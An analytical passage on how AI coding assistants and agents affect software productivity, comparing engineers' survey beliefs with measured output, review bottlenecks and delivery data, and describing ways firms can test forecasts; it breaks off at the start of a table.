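Much of the apparent conflict between engineers' beliefs and measured code quality arises because the two concern different things. Giray and colleagues found that engineers used "quality" to mean clearer documentation and fuller tests as well as fewer defects. AI may well improve documentation and tests. In the first phase of the trial by Borg and colleagues, 46% of AI users added new unit tests (tests of small parts of a program), compared with 31% of the others, and 79% added comments, compared with 54%. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, and some of the comments may be useless. Still, an engineer who sees more tests and comments can reasonably say that her work has improved, even if the project as a whole is becoming more complex.

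She also judges one change at a time, while her company is affected by all of them. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month and later reverts 11 of them. With agents, it merges 124, the 24% increase that Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated at Microsoft, and reverts the same proportion. The team now reverts nearly 14 a month, even though each pull request is as good as before.

The surveys and studies also cover different time spans. Engineers answer surveys based on recent work. Borg and colleagues observed a single later change, Kraishan followed code for 90 days, and He and colleagues followed most projects for at least six months after adoption. The results look worse in the longest study, but it also used a different measure and tool, so time may not be the reason. Security flaws can stay hidden for years, and a survey of satisfied users would not reveal them.

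Some of the conflict is real, however. Between 59% and 82% of respondents in these surveys say that AI improves quality, but neither the trial nor the studies of pull requests found the general improvement that such broad agreement suggests. A small improvement is still possible, because the surveys rarely ask how much better the code has become. Participants in the study by Perry and colleagues were wrong about the security of code they had just written. They used an early assistant, but today's agents can also write insecure code that runs correctly, and engineers who only run the code have no way of noticing that it is insecure.

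## Does the whole development process become more efficient?

In the Oulu survey, practitioners rated AI's effect on their process below its effect on productivity, and company records show a similar pattern. Engineers produce more code and more pull requests, but the few studies that follow the work through to release find a much smaller gain, if any. Faster coding shortens only one part of the process and can lengthen others.

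### How much can faster coding save?

Let p be the share of working time that a team spent on coding before it had AI, and s the speed multiplier on coding. If the old total is 1 and nothing else changes:

new total time = (1 − p) + p/s

Suppose coding takes 30% of a team's time and AI doubles its speed (p = 0.3 and s = 2). Coding now takes 15% of the old total and everything else still takes 70%, so the total falls by 15%. If the new code needs extra review that takes 10% of the old total, the team saves only 5%.

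| Share spent coding | Speed multiplier on coding | Extra review | New total | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2x | None | 85% | 1.18x |
| 30% | 2x | 10% | 95% | 1.05x |
| 30% | 10x | None | 73% | 1.37x |
| 16% | 2x | None | 92% | 1.09x |
| 16% | 2x | 10% | 102% | 0.98x |

The 16% figure for the time developers spend writing code comes from a February 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, cited in Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). It is close to the 15% that Houck and colleagues give for new code. A figure of about 30% fits better if AI also speeds up testing and debugging. With 16%, a doubling of coding speed and 10% more review would leave the team slightly worse off.

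The p in the formula should be coding's share of the week before a team adopts AI, and these shares mostly describe work before agents were common. Measuring p after adoption gives the wrong answer, because coding then takes up less of the week. In the first row, coding's share falls to 15 parts in 85, or about 18%. A manager who put 18% into the formula would calculate a saving of 9% when the real one was 15%.

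The formula covers hours of work, but customers notice calendar time, which includes the days a change can spend waiting for review. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 22. With AI, the team opens 25. It now writes 25% more but merges only 10% more, and the backlog grows by three a week. After 11 weeks, 33 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will wait a week and a half for review. In practice, the team would probably respond before then, for example by reviewing less carefully.

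### From pull request to finished issue

The largest study to continue following work after code is merged suggests that review causes delays. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code, calendars and issues tracked in Jira. They compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

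| Measure | Change with AI assistants | Change with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | No significant change |

For assistants, only the change in commits is statistically significant. For agents, all three increases in code are.

Teams resolve an issue once its code is running in production, so resolved issues are closer to finished work than pull requests are. The estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. A smaller increase is possible, so up to about half of the extra pull requests may have turned into finished work. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide a gain. They trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change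 in the average predicted time.

A firm could also benefit by producing the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so some firms may have employed fewer engineers without the study detecting it.

With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is consistent with a bottleneck in review, but it does not prove that review alone kept finished work from growing. The study also assumes that early adopters would otherwise have developed like the other firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams and so benefits when companies worry about bottlenecks. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential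 information.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set a "2x" target, measured in merged pull requests, and reached it in ten months. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and the gain grew to about 50% as they used it more. By the end, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human reviewers did, and the human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

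Yet the share of merged changes that developers reversed and the share they had to fix both stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough of the serious mistakes, or perhaps many of the human comments had never prevented failures. But reviewers also object to code that works but is hard to maintain, and those problems wouldn't show up in either measure within a few months. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the company's experience is weak evidence of what AI caused.

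Studies of public projects don't settle which response is more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), many of these studies use the same collection of pull requests by AI agents but reach different conclusions about whether review takes more or less effort. Their results depend on which agents and projects they include.

*Bridging Strategy and Execution in the Age of AI Agents* (Bozhinov, 2026) reports that teams using AI merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%, the size of pull requests by 154%, and bugs per developer by 9%. These figures match those that Faros AI published in 2025 from the records of more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Faros AI sells software for analysing such records, and the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI.

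Most of the increase in review time is probably waiting. If reviewers spent 91% more effort on each of 98% more pull requests, their total work would almost quadruple (1.91 × 1.98 ≈ 3.8), and few teams could find that many hours. If the 9% increase in bugs covers the same people as the 98% increase in pull requests, bugs per pull request fell by about 45% (1.09 / 1.98 ≈ 0.55) even though the pull requests were much larger, but customers would still encounter more bugs in total.

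### Throughput and instability

DORA's four best-known measures cover the last part of the development process. Two measure throughput by how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. The other two are the share of changes that cause a failure and how long the team takes to recover. A team is unstable if many of its releases fail or have to be reversed.

DORA's 2025 report links AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability, according to *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026). Suppose a team used to make 20 releases a month, of which two failed, and now makes 25, of which three fail. It delivers 22 working releases instead of 18, but has to deal with three failures instead of two. That is a good trade for a small internal tool but may not be for a payment system.

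The evidence is what people reported about their teams' releases in questionnaires, so it can't show that AI caused the change. DORA is part of Google, which sells AI coding tools and cloud services.

In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) presents DORA's explanation that AI strengthens whatever a team already does well or badly. Sev lists some practices that DORA associates with better results, such as good internal platforms, reliable ways to undo a change, and working in small batches. Small batches matter because AI makes it easy to produce a very large change, which is harder to review and reverse.

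If AI is an amplifier, the gap between strong and weak teams should widen. Records from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, fit that prediction. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million workflows, the automated sequences that build and test a change. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but nearly all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. The median team's activity on feature branches, where engineers work on a change before it joins the shared code, grew by 15%.

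CircleCI (2026) attributes the leading teams' results to faster feedback and better test selection. But the company sells services for both, and teams that were already growing quickly may have invested more in testing.

By August 2026, some of the problems had eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, reports on another 22 million workflows. The success rate on the main branch, which holds the shared code, had recovered from a five-year low. Workflows finished sooner, and developers repaired a broken main branch faster, although they were running more checks. But most teams were still not delivering faster, and the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen 40% since the first quarter.

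CircleCI's explanation is that teams start more work than they can finish. A simple rule of queueing theory, Little's law, shows why this delays everything:

average time to finish = work in progress / work finished per day

A team that has 20 open changes and finishes four a day takes an average of five days to finish each change. If agents raise the number of open changes to 28 and the team still finishes four a day, the average rises to seven days, so customers wait longer even though engineers have started more work. Workflow counts are only a rough guide to the number of open changes, because an agent may test the same change many times.

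Results also depend on how long after adoption they are measured. DORA's May 2026 report on the return on AI investment describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). The study of Cursor in open-source projects, by contrast, found an initial burst of output that faded after two months. A company that measures only its first quarter with a new tool could therefore underestimate or overestimate the lasting effect.

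### Atlassian's fall from 68% to 26%

In Atlassian's surveys, the benefits of AI seem to have shrunk sharply. In 2025, 68% of developers reported saving more than ten hours a week. In 2026, only 26% reported saving ten or more, according to InfoQ, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI.

In March 2025, Atlassian surveyed 1,750 developers and 1,750 managers in six countries. The later survey covered more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders worldwide, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). With samples this large, chance would explain a difference of only a few points, so the fall must come from a real change, the mix of respondents or the way Atlassian asked.

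The question may have changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Atlassian asked how many hours a week AI saved on tasks that developers would otherwise do manually, in all their work and not just coding. Inside IT does not give the 2026 wording. Atlassian had changed the question before. In 2024, it asked how much AI tools improved productivity, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The different cut-off can't explain the fall, because the 68% counts people who save 11 hours or more. A 2026 figure that also includes people who save exactly ten hours should, if anything, be higher.

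The 2025 figure is also hard to believe. Developers claimed to save about 15 hours a week on average, taking the middle of each band, which is more than a third of a 40-hour week. IDC estimated that they spent only about six hours a week writing code, so most of the saving would have had to come from searching, documentation, testing and other work. Half of the developers in the same survey said they lost more than ten hours a week to inefficiencies. At BNY Mellon, most engineers put the saving from Copilot at less than an hour. Part of the fall may therefore have come from developers giving less exaggerated answers.

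*AI in engineering* (2026), from Atlassian's own subsidiary DX, shows the opposite trend, with developers reporting that they save more time with AI every quarter. DX's customers are not representative of the industry either, but its figures make it risky to conclude that AI saved engineers much less time in 2026 than in 2025.

Inside IT reports that, in other answers from 2026, 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, while 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI's code. About half said that searching for information (51%) and meetings (50%) slowed them down. These answers are compatible, because faster coding doesn't shorten meetings. Inside IT also states that 72% experienced more friction than before AI, but that is exactly the share left over after InfoQ's 28%, so it probably includes everyone who noticed no difference.

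### From writing to checking

When an AI tool writes the code, the engineer has to explain the task, read the result, correct it and often ask again. A colleague then reviews a change that its author may not fully understand. *The Fast and Spurious* surveyed 415 practitioners from 56 open-source communities about how their work had changed, and compared frequent users of AI with people who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

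| Reported change | Frequent users | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More work items closed | 55.9% | 9.1% |
| More commits | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| More test cases written | 56.5% | 24.8% |
| More code reviews | 25.1% | 9.8% |

About three-quarters of frequent users did not spend more time writing code, so longer coding hours do not explain most of the extra output. But 84.3% said AI had not reduced their review time, and more than 90% reported no change in their meeting time. One respondent estimated that AI gets a task 70% done in a few minutes, but that the remaining 30% takes nearly as long as the whole task used to, because someone has to check the code thoroughly.

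Some of this work falls on other people. One respondent complained that colleagues save time by generating code and documents that others must then spend far more time correcting. Suppose an engineer saves an hour by using AI to write a change, but two reviewers each spend 20 minutes longer on it than they would have spent on code she had written herself. The team has saved only 20 minutes, but she could truthfully answer 60 if a survey asked how much time AI saved her.

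The survey in *The Fast and Spurious* did not measure total effort, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that effort mostly moves from one part of the work to another while the total stays roughly constant. The 84.3% also includes people whose review time did not change. One respondent spent more time on projects than before, but far less than the same work would have taken by hand, and got better test coverage. The most vivid comments about the burden come from the 206 people who answered an optional question, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer it.

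Still, a 2026 survey by Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools, describes a similar shift. It covered 700 developers and other engineering professionals, and 81% of the engineering leaders said that much of the time saved on coding now goes into reviewing AI's work, CIO Dive reports. Harness estimates that nearly a third of a developer's day goes to work that ordinary productivity measures miss. Some of that work existed before AI, so the full third can't be counted as extra review in the formula.

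### Agents in the later stages

The time outside coding is not fixed, because AI can also help with reviews, tests and maintenance. If coding takes 30% of a team's time and doubles in speed, and another 30% of its work becomes 1.25 times as fast, the new total is:

0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.3/1.25 = 0.79

The team saves 21% instead of 15%. To save that much through coding alone, it would have to code more than three times as fast. A modest improvement in other work can therefore add as much as a large further improvement in coding.

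There are some early signs of such improvements. Houck and colleagues describe 3,000 developers at Microsoft who used an agent to help with failures in running systems. The time they needed to contain a failure improved 2.4 times as fast as in the company as a whole. This compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean they contained each failure 2.4 times as fast, and the researchers point out that it was not a controlled experiment. Another AI tool at Microsoft, which helped new employees set up their computers and find their way around the code, cut the time to their first pull request by 65%.

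AI reviewers are also spreading. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that, of 207 open-source projects that adopted them, 32% moved quickly to agents and 46% introduced AI gradually. How much work these reviewers save depends on what they find. Research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that agents focus more on style than on deeper problems. *The Fast and Spurious* recommends using an agent for a first check, which could still spare people the routine comments.

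Faster coding may also require a company to change the rest of its development process. At Spotify, the number of merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by changing how it tests and monitors its software, increasing its capacity to undo releases, and automating more maintenance. Estimates of the savings from AI should account for the time engineers spend on this work.

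Researchers quoted by MIT's business school expect AI to take on more of these bottlenecks as it improves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Some bottlenecks can also be reduced without AI. In late 2025, a Microsoft organisation with thousands of developers set out to reduce unnecessary meetings. Houck and colleagues report that within eight weeks its developers had gained 2.1 hours of uninterrupted time a week and were completing pull requests at a 13% higher rate, an increase about four times that of a control group.

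## Why do expectations and measurements differ?

Studies that ask developers about AI find benefits more often than studies that measure their time or output. The most complete count is in a review by Wittig and colleagues, which covers 45 papers on AI coding assistants and 187 markers. Twenty-seven of the papers examined developer productivity explicitly, and the other 18 examined related outcomes such as satisfaction or stress.

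### 167 results, sorted by direction

Wittig and colleagues took 167 results from the 27 productivity papers and classed each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The table divides these results in two ways, first by kind of marker and then by how the papers reported them.

| Results | Number | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived markers | 90 | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
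| Objective markers | 77 | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% |
| Tendencies | 54 | 81.5% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Proportions of answers | 37 | 56.8% | 0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| Statistical tests | 76 | 53.9% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 1.3% |
| All | 167 | 63.5% | 10.2% | 22.8% | 3.6% |

A tendency is the direction of an effect, reported without a test, for example that interviewees felt faster. Tendencies were negative about as often as tested results, but far less often neutral. Researchers who don't test for an effect seem reluctant to conclude that nothing changed.

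The rules Wittig and colleagues used to classify results produce some of the difference. They classified results reported as proportions by the most common kind of answer, or as "mixed" if two kinds were within five percentage points of each other. They classified statistically tested results by whether they were significant. A survey in which 50% of developers see a gain, 30% see no change and 20% see a loss therefore counts as positive, but a trial that finds an 18% time saving with a confidence interval that includes zero, as METR's second trial did for its returning developers, counts as neutral.

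Wittig and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce differences at least this large. It would do so less than 5% of the time for the difference between perceived and objective markers (p < 0.05), and less than 0.1% of the time for the difference between the ways of reporting (p < 0.001). But the test assumes that the 167 results are independent. Each paper supplied about six on average, and results from the same people using the same tool tend to be similar. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the p-values suggest, and Wittig and colleagues call these tests exploratory.

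Counting only the direction of each result also leaves out its size. If ten surveys reported a 50% saving and ten trials found 2%, all 20 results would be positive and the table would show no gap. Wittig and colleagues could not average the sizes because the papers reported even task time in incompatible ways, including minutes, percentages and ratings on a scale.

The table also can't show that any developer was wrong, because the perceived and objective results mostly come from different people. According to METR, only the trial by Becker and colleagues has compared survey answers with field-experiment measurements of the same quantity for the same people. The developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The trial is a useful check on the explanations that follow, because several of them can't account for its result.

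### Easier work can feel faster

People may judge how long a task took by how much effort it required. Waiting for an agent is less tiring than writing code, so two hours with AI might feel shorter than 90 minutes without it. The participant in METR's first trial who felt that repetitive work had become a game may have misjudged time in this way.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, 51% of technical users said agents had lowered their cognitive load, and 31% said agents had raised it.

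*Evolving with AI* (2026) combines a survey of developers with logs of how much developers typed. About 82% of respondents said that AI tools had increased their productivity, but only 57% said that they spent less time coding. So at least a quarter felt more productive without thinking that they spent less time coding. They may have felt this way because the work was easier, or because they got more done. In the logs, AI users' typing increased by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users, but typing measures neither effort nor finished work, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

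The SAP study counts against this explanation. The developers in it found tasks more mentally demanding with AI, yet they still believed that AI made them more productive.

Lobentanzer describes better evidence, from medicine, that people are poor at sensing saved time. In a study of 252 physicians with AI tools that draft notes from their consultations, about 87% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their perceptions had no overall link to changes in their recorded times. Heavier use of the tool was associated with slightly less documentation time, so the physicians may have been right as a group, even though an individual's answer did not reliably indicate that person's own saving.

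### Successes are easy to remember

In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, one person described drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finishing it in two days instead of two weeks. Another completed "a yearly project in 2 months". A single success like these could dominate an engineer's impression of a whole month.

Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish a document in two days instead of ten, and spends the other 18 working days of the month on tasks that AI doesn't speed up. The month's work would have taken 28 days without AI instead of 20, so her overall speedup is 1.4x. If she answers a survey with the document in mind, she will report a speedup of 5x.

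The survey invited success stories, so it can't show that people forget failures. There is some indirect evidence in a large study of Copilot users, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that perceived productivity was strongly related to how often people accepted the tool's suggestions. Accepting a suggestion is an obvious, immediate success, while a developer may not spend time finding a bug in it until a week later. However, people may also accept more suggestions because the suggestions are better.

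The SAP diary also fits this explanation, because developers were less positive about tasks they had just finished with AI than about AI in general.

Engineers do remember some of the failures. Wittig and colleagues found eight results on how developers assessed the AI tools themselves, and five were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. In METR's first trial, developers were already too optimistic before they started a task, so selective memory of the trial can't have caused that optimism, although memories of earlier successes could have.

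### The job that nobody did

To say how much time AI saved, an engineer has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Even ordinary time estimates are difficult. METR cites data from Anthropic in which people's estimates for software tasks had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual times, which is good enough to tell long tasks from short ones but leaves large errors. An engineer can check an ordinary estimate once the task is finished, but never learns how long a task done with AI would have taken by hand.

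Lobentanzer links high expectations to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also underestimate how long work will take without AI. If an engineer expects a job to take 100 minutes without AI and 76 with it, she expects to save 24%. If the job takes 30% longer than she expects either way, the real times are 130 minutes and about 99, and she still saves 24%. The planning fallacy makes her overestimate the percentage saved only if she underestimates the time by a larger percentage when she uses AI, perhaps because she doesn't foresee how often she will have to correct it.

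A vague baseline may explain why METR's survey respondents gave different answers when the same question was asked in two ways, but vagueness alone doesn't make answers higher.

Some popular multipliers don't compare AI-assisted work with unaided work. The largest of the loosely defined multipliers documented in *Vibe Coding* is a roughly fivefold gain in output, which a developer reported after comparing two AI tools, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

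### Time saved for whom?

Surveys and trials often measure different things. An engineer may be right that AI has tripled her speed on some tasks even if the value of her work has hardly changed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues distinguish between what developers report, how they perform on controlled tasks and what they ship, and warn that what developers report may not match what they ship.

Survey questions about time saved with AI usually leave out the time other people spend on its output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* points out that its survey asked respondents only how much time their own tool had saved or lost them. The answers therefore exclude time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. InfoQ reports that, in Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

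Engineers may also not fully account for their own effort when they estimate how much time the tools save. In the case study, 21% of respondents described the work of prompting and steering agents, and 18% described the work of checking output, which sometimes took longer than the time saved. Another 24% mentioned setup, outages and other problems with the tools.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. In both rounds, 69% thought they spent less time overall on six development tasks. By the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, but reviewing was the only task for which the average answer showed no reduction. Developers evidently notice that some of their work takes no less time, which researchers would miss if they asked only about coding.

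Differences in what the figures measure can explain much of the gap between a threefold gain in speed and 24% more pull requests. They can't explain the gap between estimated and recorded times in METR's first trial, because both covered the time developers spent on their own issues.

### Who answers, and who is watching

Enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about AI. METR's survey found large gains, but few of the people METR emailed answered it. A majority of Copilot users at BNY Mellon answered the bank's survey, which found small gains.

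The same effect may help explain why METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value. They were far more likely to respond than outsiders, so the employees' average includes more people with no strong interest in the question.

An unrepresentative sample can make the average answer higher than it would be across the profession, but it doesn't make any individual's answer wrong. It therefore can't explain why the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own times.

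Pressure from employers could make individual answers less truthful, because developers who feel pushed to use AI have good reason to tell their company that the tools are helping. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the technology consultancy Adaptavist. Of those surveyed, 52% said they use AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations, and 47% said their employers judge them on how much they use it rather than on the quality of their work. In addition, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric, and 37% worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use AI.

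These figures show that workers feel pressure to use AI, but they don't show that workers answer dishonestly about its benefits. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) does report that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. By contrast, *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe in which employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. Faking a skill is different from exaggerating a benefit, so both reports could be right. Neither is specifically about engineers.

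Pressure probably matters most when the employer runs the survey and can see who gave which answer. Adaptavist's respondents were willing to criticize AI, and 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely if they could. No employer ran METR's survey, which went to academics and founders as well as employees, yet the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. In its first trial, METR paid developers by the hour whether or not they used AI, and they still overestimated the benefit. Pressure may inflate some company surveys, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

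Targets for AI use could also widen the gap by lowering the measured gain. If developers use AI on tasks where it doesn't help, just to meet a target, some of that use wastes time.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

Surveys and experiments often cover different generations of tools. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when agents could do much more on their own. The difference between the results of a 2026 survey and a 2022 experiment therefore combines respondents' errors with several years of improvement in the tools.

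The gap remains even when expectations and measurements come from the same period. METR's first trial found it between beliefs and recorded times from the same months. In early 2026, METR's survey respondents estimated that AI made their work up to twice as valuable, while Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged 24% more pull requests. Those engineers would have doubled their output only if the AI tools they were already using had raised it by about 60% (2 / 1.24 ≈ 1.61).

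The tasks in a trial may also not represent developers' usual work. In late 2025, developers in METR's trial withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the measured time saving too small. METR also thinks that trials in which developers complete issues one at a time may understate the benefit for people who run several agents at once.

Even so, METR measured an 18% time saving for returning developers in late 2025, close to the 20% that the original group had wrongly believed they were saving several months earlier. The estimate is imprecise, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of the original optimism was merely premature.

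### The argument that engineers overestimate

Lobentanzer argues that people systematically expect too much of AI, and finds the same pattern in software and medicine. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, its note-taking tool for clinicians, saved an average of five minutes per patient encounter. One study found that it saved about 46 seconds per patient, and a study of a similar product found a saving of 57 seconds per note. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, DAX had no significant effect on the time spent on notes, while a competitor, Nabla, cut it by 9.5%. Physicians used the tools in about a third of visits.

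The medical comparison is mostly between a vendor's claim and a measurement, so it provides little evidence about whether users are too optimistic. The study of 252 physicians is more relevant to that question.

Lobentanzer gives three main reasons for disappointing results. The tools fit badly into existing ways of working, people have to check the output, and the advertised benefit is often a different quantity from the one researchers measure. Poor fit and checking explain why the real gain is small, but not why people fail to predict that it will be small. An engineer who knows from experience that checking takes 20 minutes could include that time in her forecast. When the advertised and measured quantities differ, results can fall short of expectations even if nobody has made a mistake.

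Lobentanzer also attributes the slowdown in METR's first trial to the time developers spent reviewing, debugging and integrating AI-generated code. Becker and colleagues' own analysis of the causes is more tentative.

Engineers do not always overestimate AI, even when their estimates concern the same people, tasks and unit as the measurement. Participants' estimates of the time saved were too high in METR's first trial but too low in the Copilot trial of 2022. Lobentanzer offers a plausible explanation, which is that AI can exceed expectations on a small, well-defined task and disappoint in a large project that developers already know well. If it is right, engineers misjudge how much AI's usefulness varies.

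### The argument that measurements miss real gains

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, respond to the opposite view, which they call the "measurement problem view". It holds that AI has real benefits that ordinary metrics don't capture, such as better quality, less mental strain and a wider range of work. If so, the gap between expectations and measurements should shrink as researchers measure more of these benefits.

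The best-supported explanation is that AI widens the range of work engineers do. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described using agents in unfamiliar code and for tasks they would otherwise have put off. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened without it. A trial limited to tasks developers would have done anyway leaves out this additional work. But extra work isn't necessarily useful, and respondents in the case study thought part of their agent use produced nothing of value.

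The evidence on mental strain is mixed, since nearly a third of technical users in that study reported a higher load. Neither the trial by Borg and colleagues nor the studies of agents' pull requests found a general improvement in quality large enough to make up for a small gain in speed.

Measures closer to what customers receive also show smaller gains. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses Demirer and colleagues' results to show why the amount of code can surge while what customers use changes little, and Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in resolved issues. There may still be benefits outside the finished work these researchers counted, for example in internal tools that are never released.

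Measurements can miss costs as well. Lobentanzer cites a software engineering study in which using AI impaired people's conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not significantly improve efficiency on average. A company may not notice this loss until its engineers have to repair a system that none of them understands. Better measurement could therefore lower the estimated benefit of AI.

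Cho and colleagues answer the measurement view differently. They argue that five factors limit what an organisation gains from AI, however anyone measures it: how its hierarchy connects AI specialists with the people doing the work, how capable those people are, how fast they learn, whether incentives encourage appropriate use, and whether goals can change to suit the new tools. They build these factors into an economic model, part of which, in simplified form, is:

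AI's contribution = technical potential × organisation × skill match × learning

The terms for organisation and learning lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a company's hierarchy and incentives allow 80% of AI's potential benefit, its engineers are 70% of the way up the learning curve, and their skills neither increase nor reduce that benefit. AI then delivers 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.56 of its potential benefit, or just over half.

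These numbers are only an illustration. Cho and colleagues provide no data of their own and call on other researchers to develop measures of the five factors. Their reply also does little to refute the measurement view, because a company with poor incentives may get less from AI than it could, and its records may still omit part of what it gains.

Engineers can overestimate the gains from AI while trials underestimate them. Suppose AI makes an engineer's work 1.4 times as valuable. She might say 2x because she is thinking of the projects where AI helped most, while a trial that leaves those projects out finds 1.05x. METR's first trial gives fairly direct evidence that engineers overestimate, because it compared developers' beliefs with records of the same work, but it covered 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. The evidence that trials miss gains concerns newer tools, but it is less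 direct, and nobody has measured how large the missed gains are.

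## How can an organisation test its engineers' expectations?

A company can record its engineers' forecasts before a new tool arrives, randomly assign who uses the tool or which tasks it is used for, and then measure the quantity they forecast. METR's timed trials did this for single tasks. A company can use the same method for code quality and delivery times.

Most engineers already use AI and many would refuse to work without it, so the easiest thing to test is usually the next tool or model. One group gets it immediately while the other keeps the current one. This measures only what the new tool adds over the current one, so engineers need to forecast that same difference. An engineer who instead forecasts her gain over having no AI would look far too optimistic even if she was right.

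### Recording the forecasts

An organisation can test a forecast such as "From March to May, the tasks on this list will take 20% less working time with the new agent than with the current one", but "The new agent will make us much faster" is too vague to test. Working time should include prompting, checking and making corrections after review. Lobentanzer recommends measuring outcomes in the same units as the forecasts, so that nobody can reinterpret the forecasts later.

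The company should settle the list of tasks before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise, tasks that engineers take on only because they have AI could inflate the saving. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) points out that there is no standard way to divide up work, so the company also has to decide what counts as one task.

For each task, the engineer forecasts how long it will take with the new tool and without it. Comparing both forecasts with recorded times shows whether she is too optimistic about AI or about her work in general. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) made this comparison outside software. When people worked alone, their times did not differ significantly from their predictions, but with AI they took almost a minute longer than predicted, so their error was specific to AI.

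The company should date and archive the forecasts and keep individual answers from managers, so that engineers have no reason to say what their managers want to hear. After the trial, it should ask the same engineers how much the tool helped before showing them the results. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large software company that combined surveys with a three-week diary. With regular use, developers came to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable, but did not trust AI-generated code any more. Such changes in opinion are worth recording, but they don't show how much time anyone saved.

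Paying engineers for accurate forecasts would be risky, because an engineer could make her own forecast come true by working slowly on the tasks she does without the tool. Becker and colleagues could pay outside experts for accuracy because those experts had no influence on the result.

### A planning template

Lobentanzer (2026), in *The Agentic Automation Canvas*, offers a free online form that the users and developers of a planned AI system ideally fill in together. For each expected benefit, they enter the current value, the expected value, their assumptions and how confident each side is. For time savings, they also enter the minutes people will spend overseeing the AI, which the form subtracts. Suppose a team makes 200 code changes a month, each taking 90 minutes. It expects an agent to cut this to 60 minutes, plus 12 minutes of oversight:

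net saving = 90 − 60 − 12 = 18 minutes per change

total saving = 200 × 18 minutes = 60 hours a month

Without the line for oversight, the team would have forecast 100 hours. It should also include the time colleagues spend on review.

The form records confidence only as low, medium or high, which is hard to score. A range such as "between 5 and 30 minutes" would be better because the company could later count how often the results fell inside the ranges. Lobentanzer doesn't intend the plan to be binding and expects it to change during development, so a company that wants to test the original forecast has to keep the first version. He is using the form in several projects but has not analysed the results, so there is no evidence yet that it makes forecasts more accurate.

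### Scoring five forecasts

A company can compare average times with and without AI for kinds of task that come up often, though it can't tell from a single task how much time AI saved. In this invented example, a team has done each of five kinds of task many times, choosing at random when to use the new AI tool.

| Task | Forecast time change | Measured time change | Forecast too optimistic by | Forecast rank | Measured rank |
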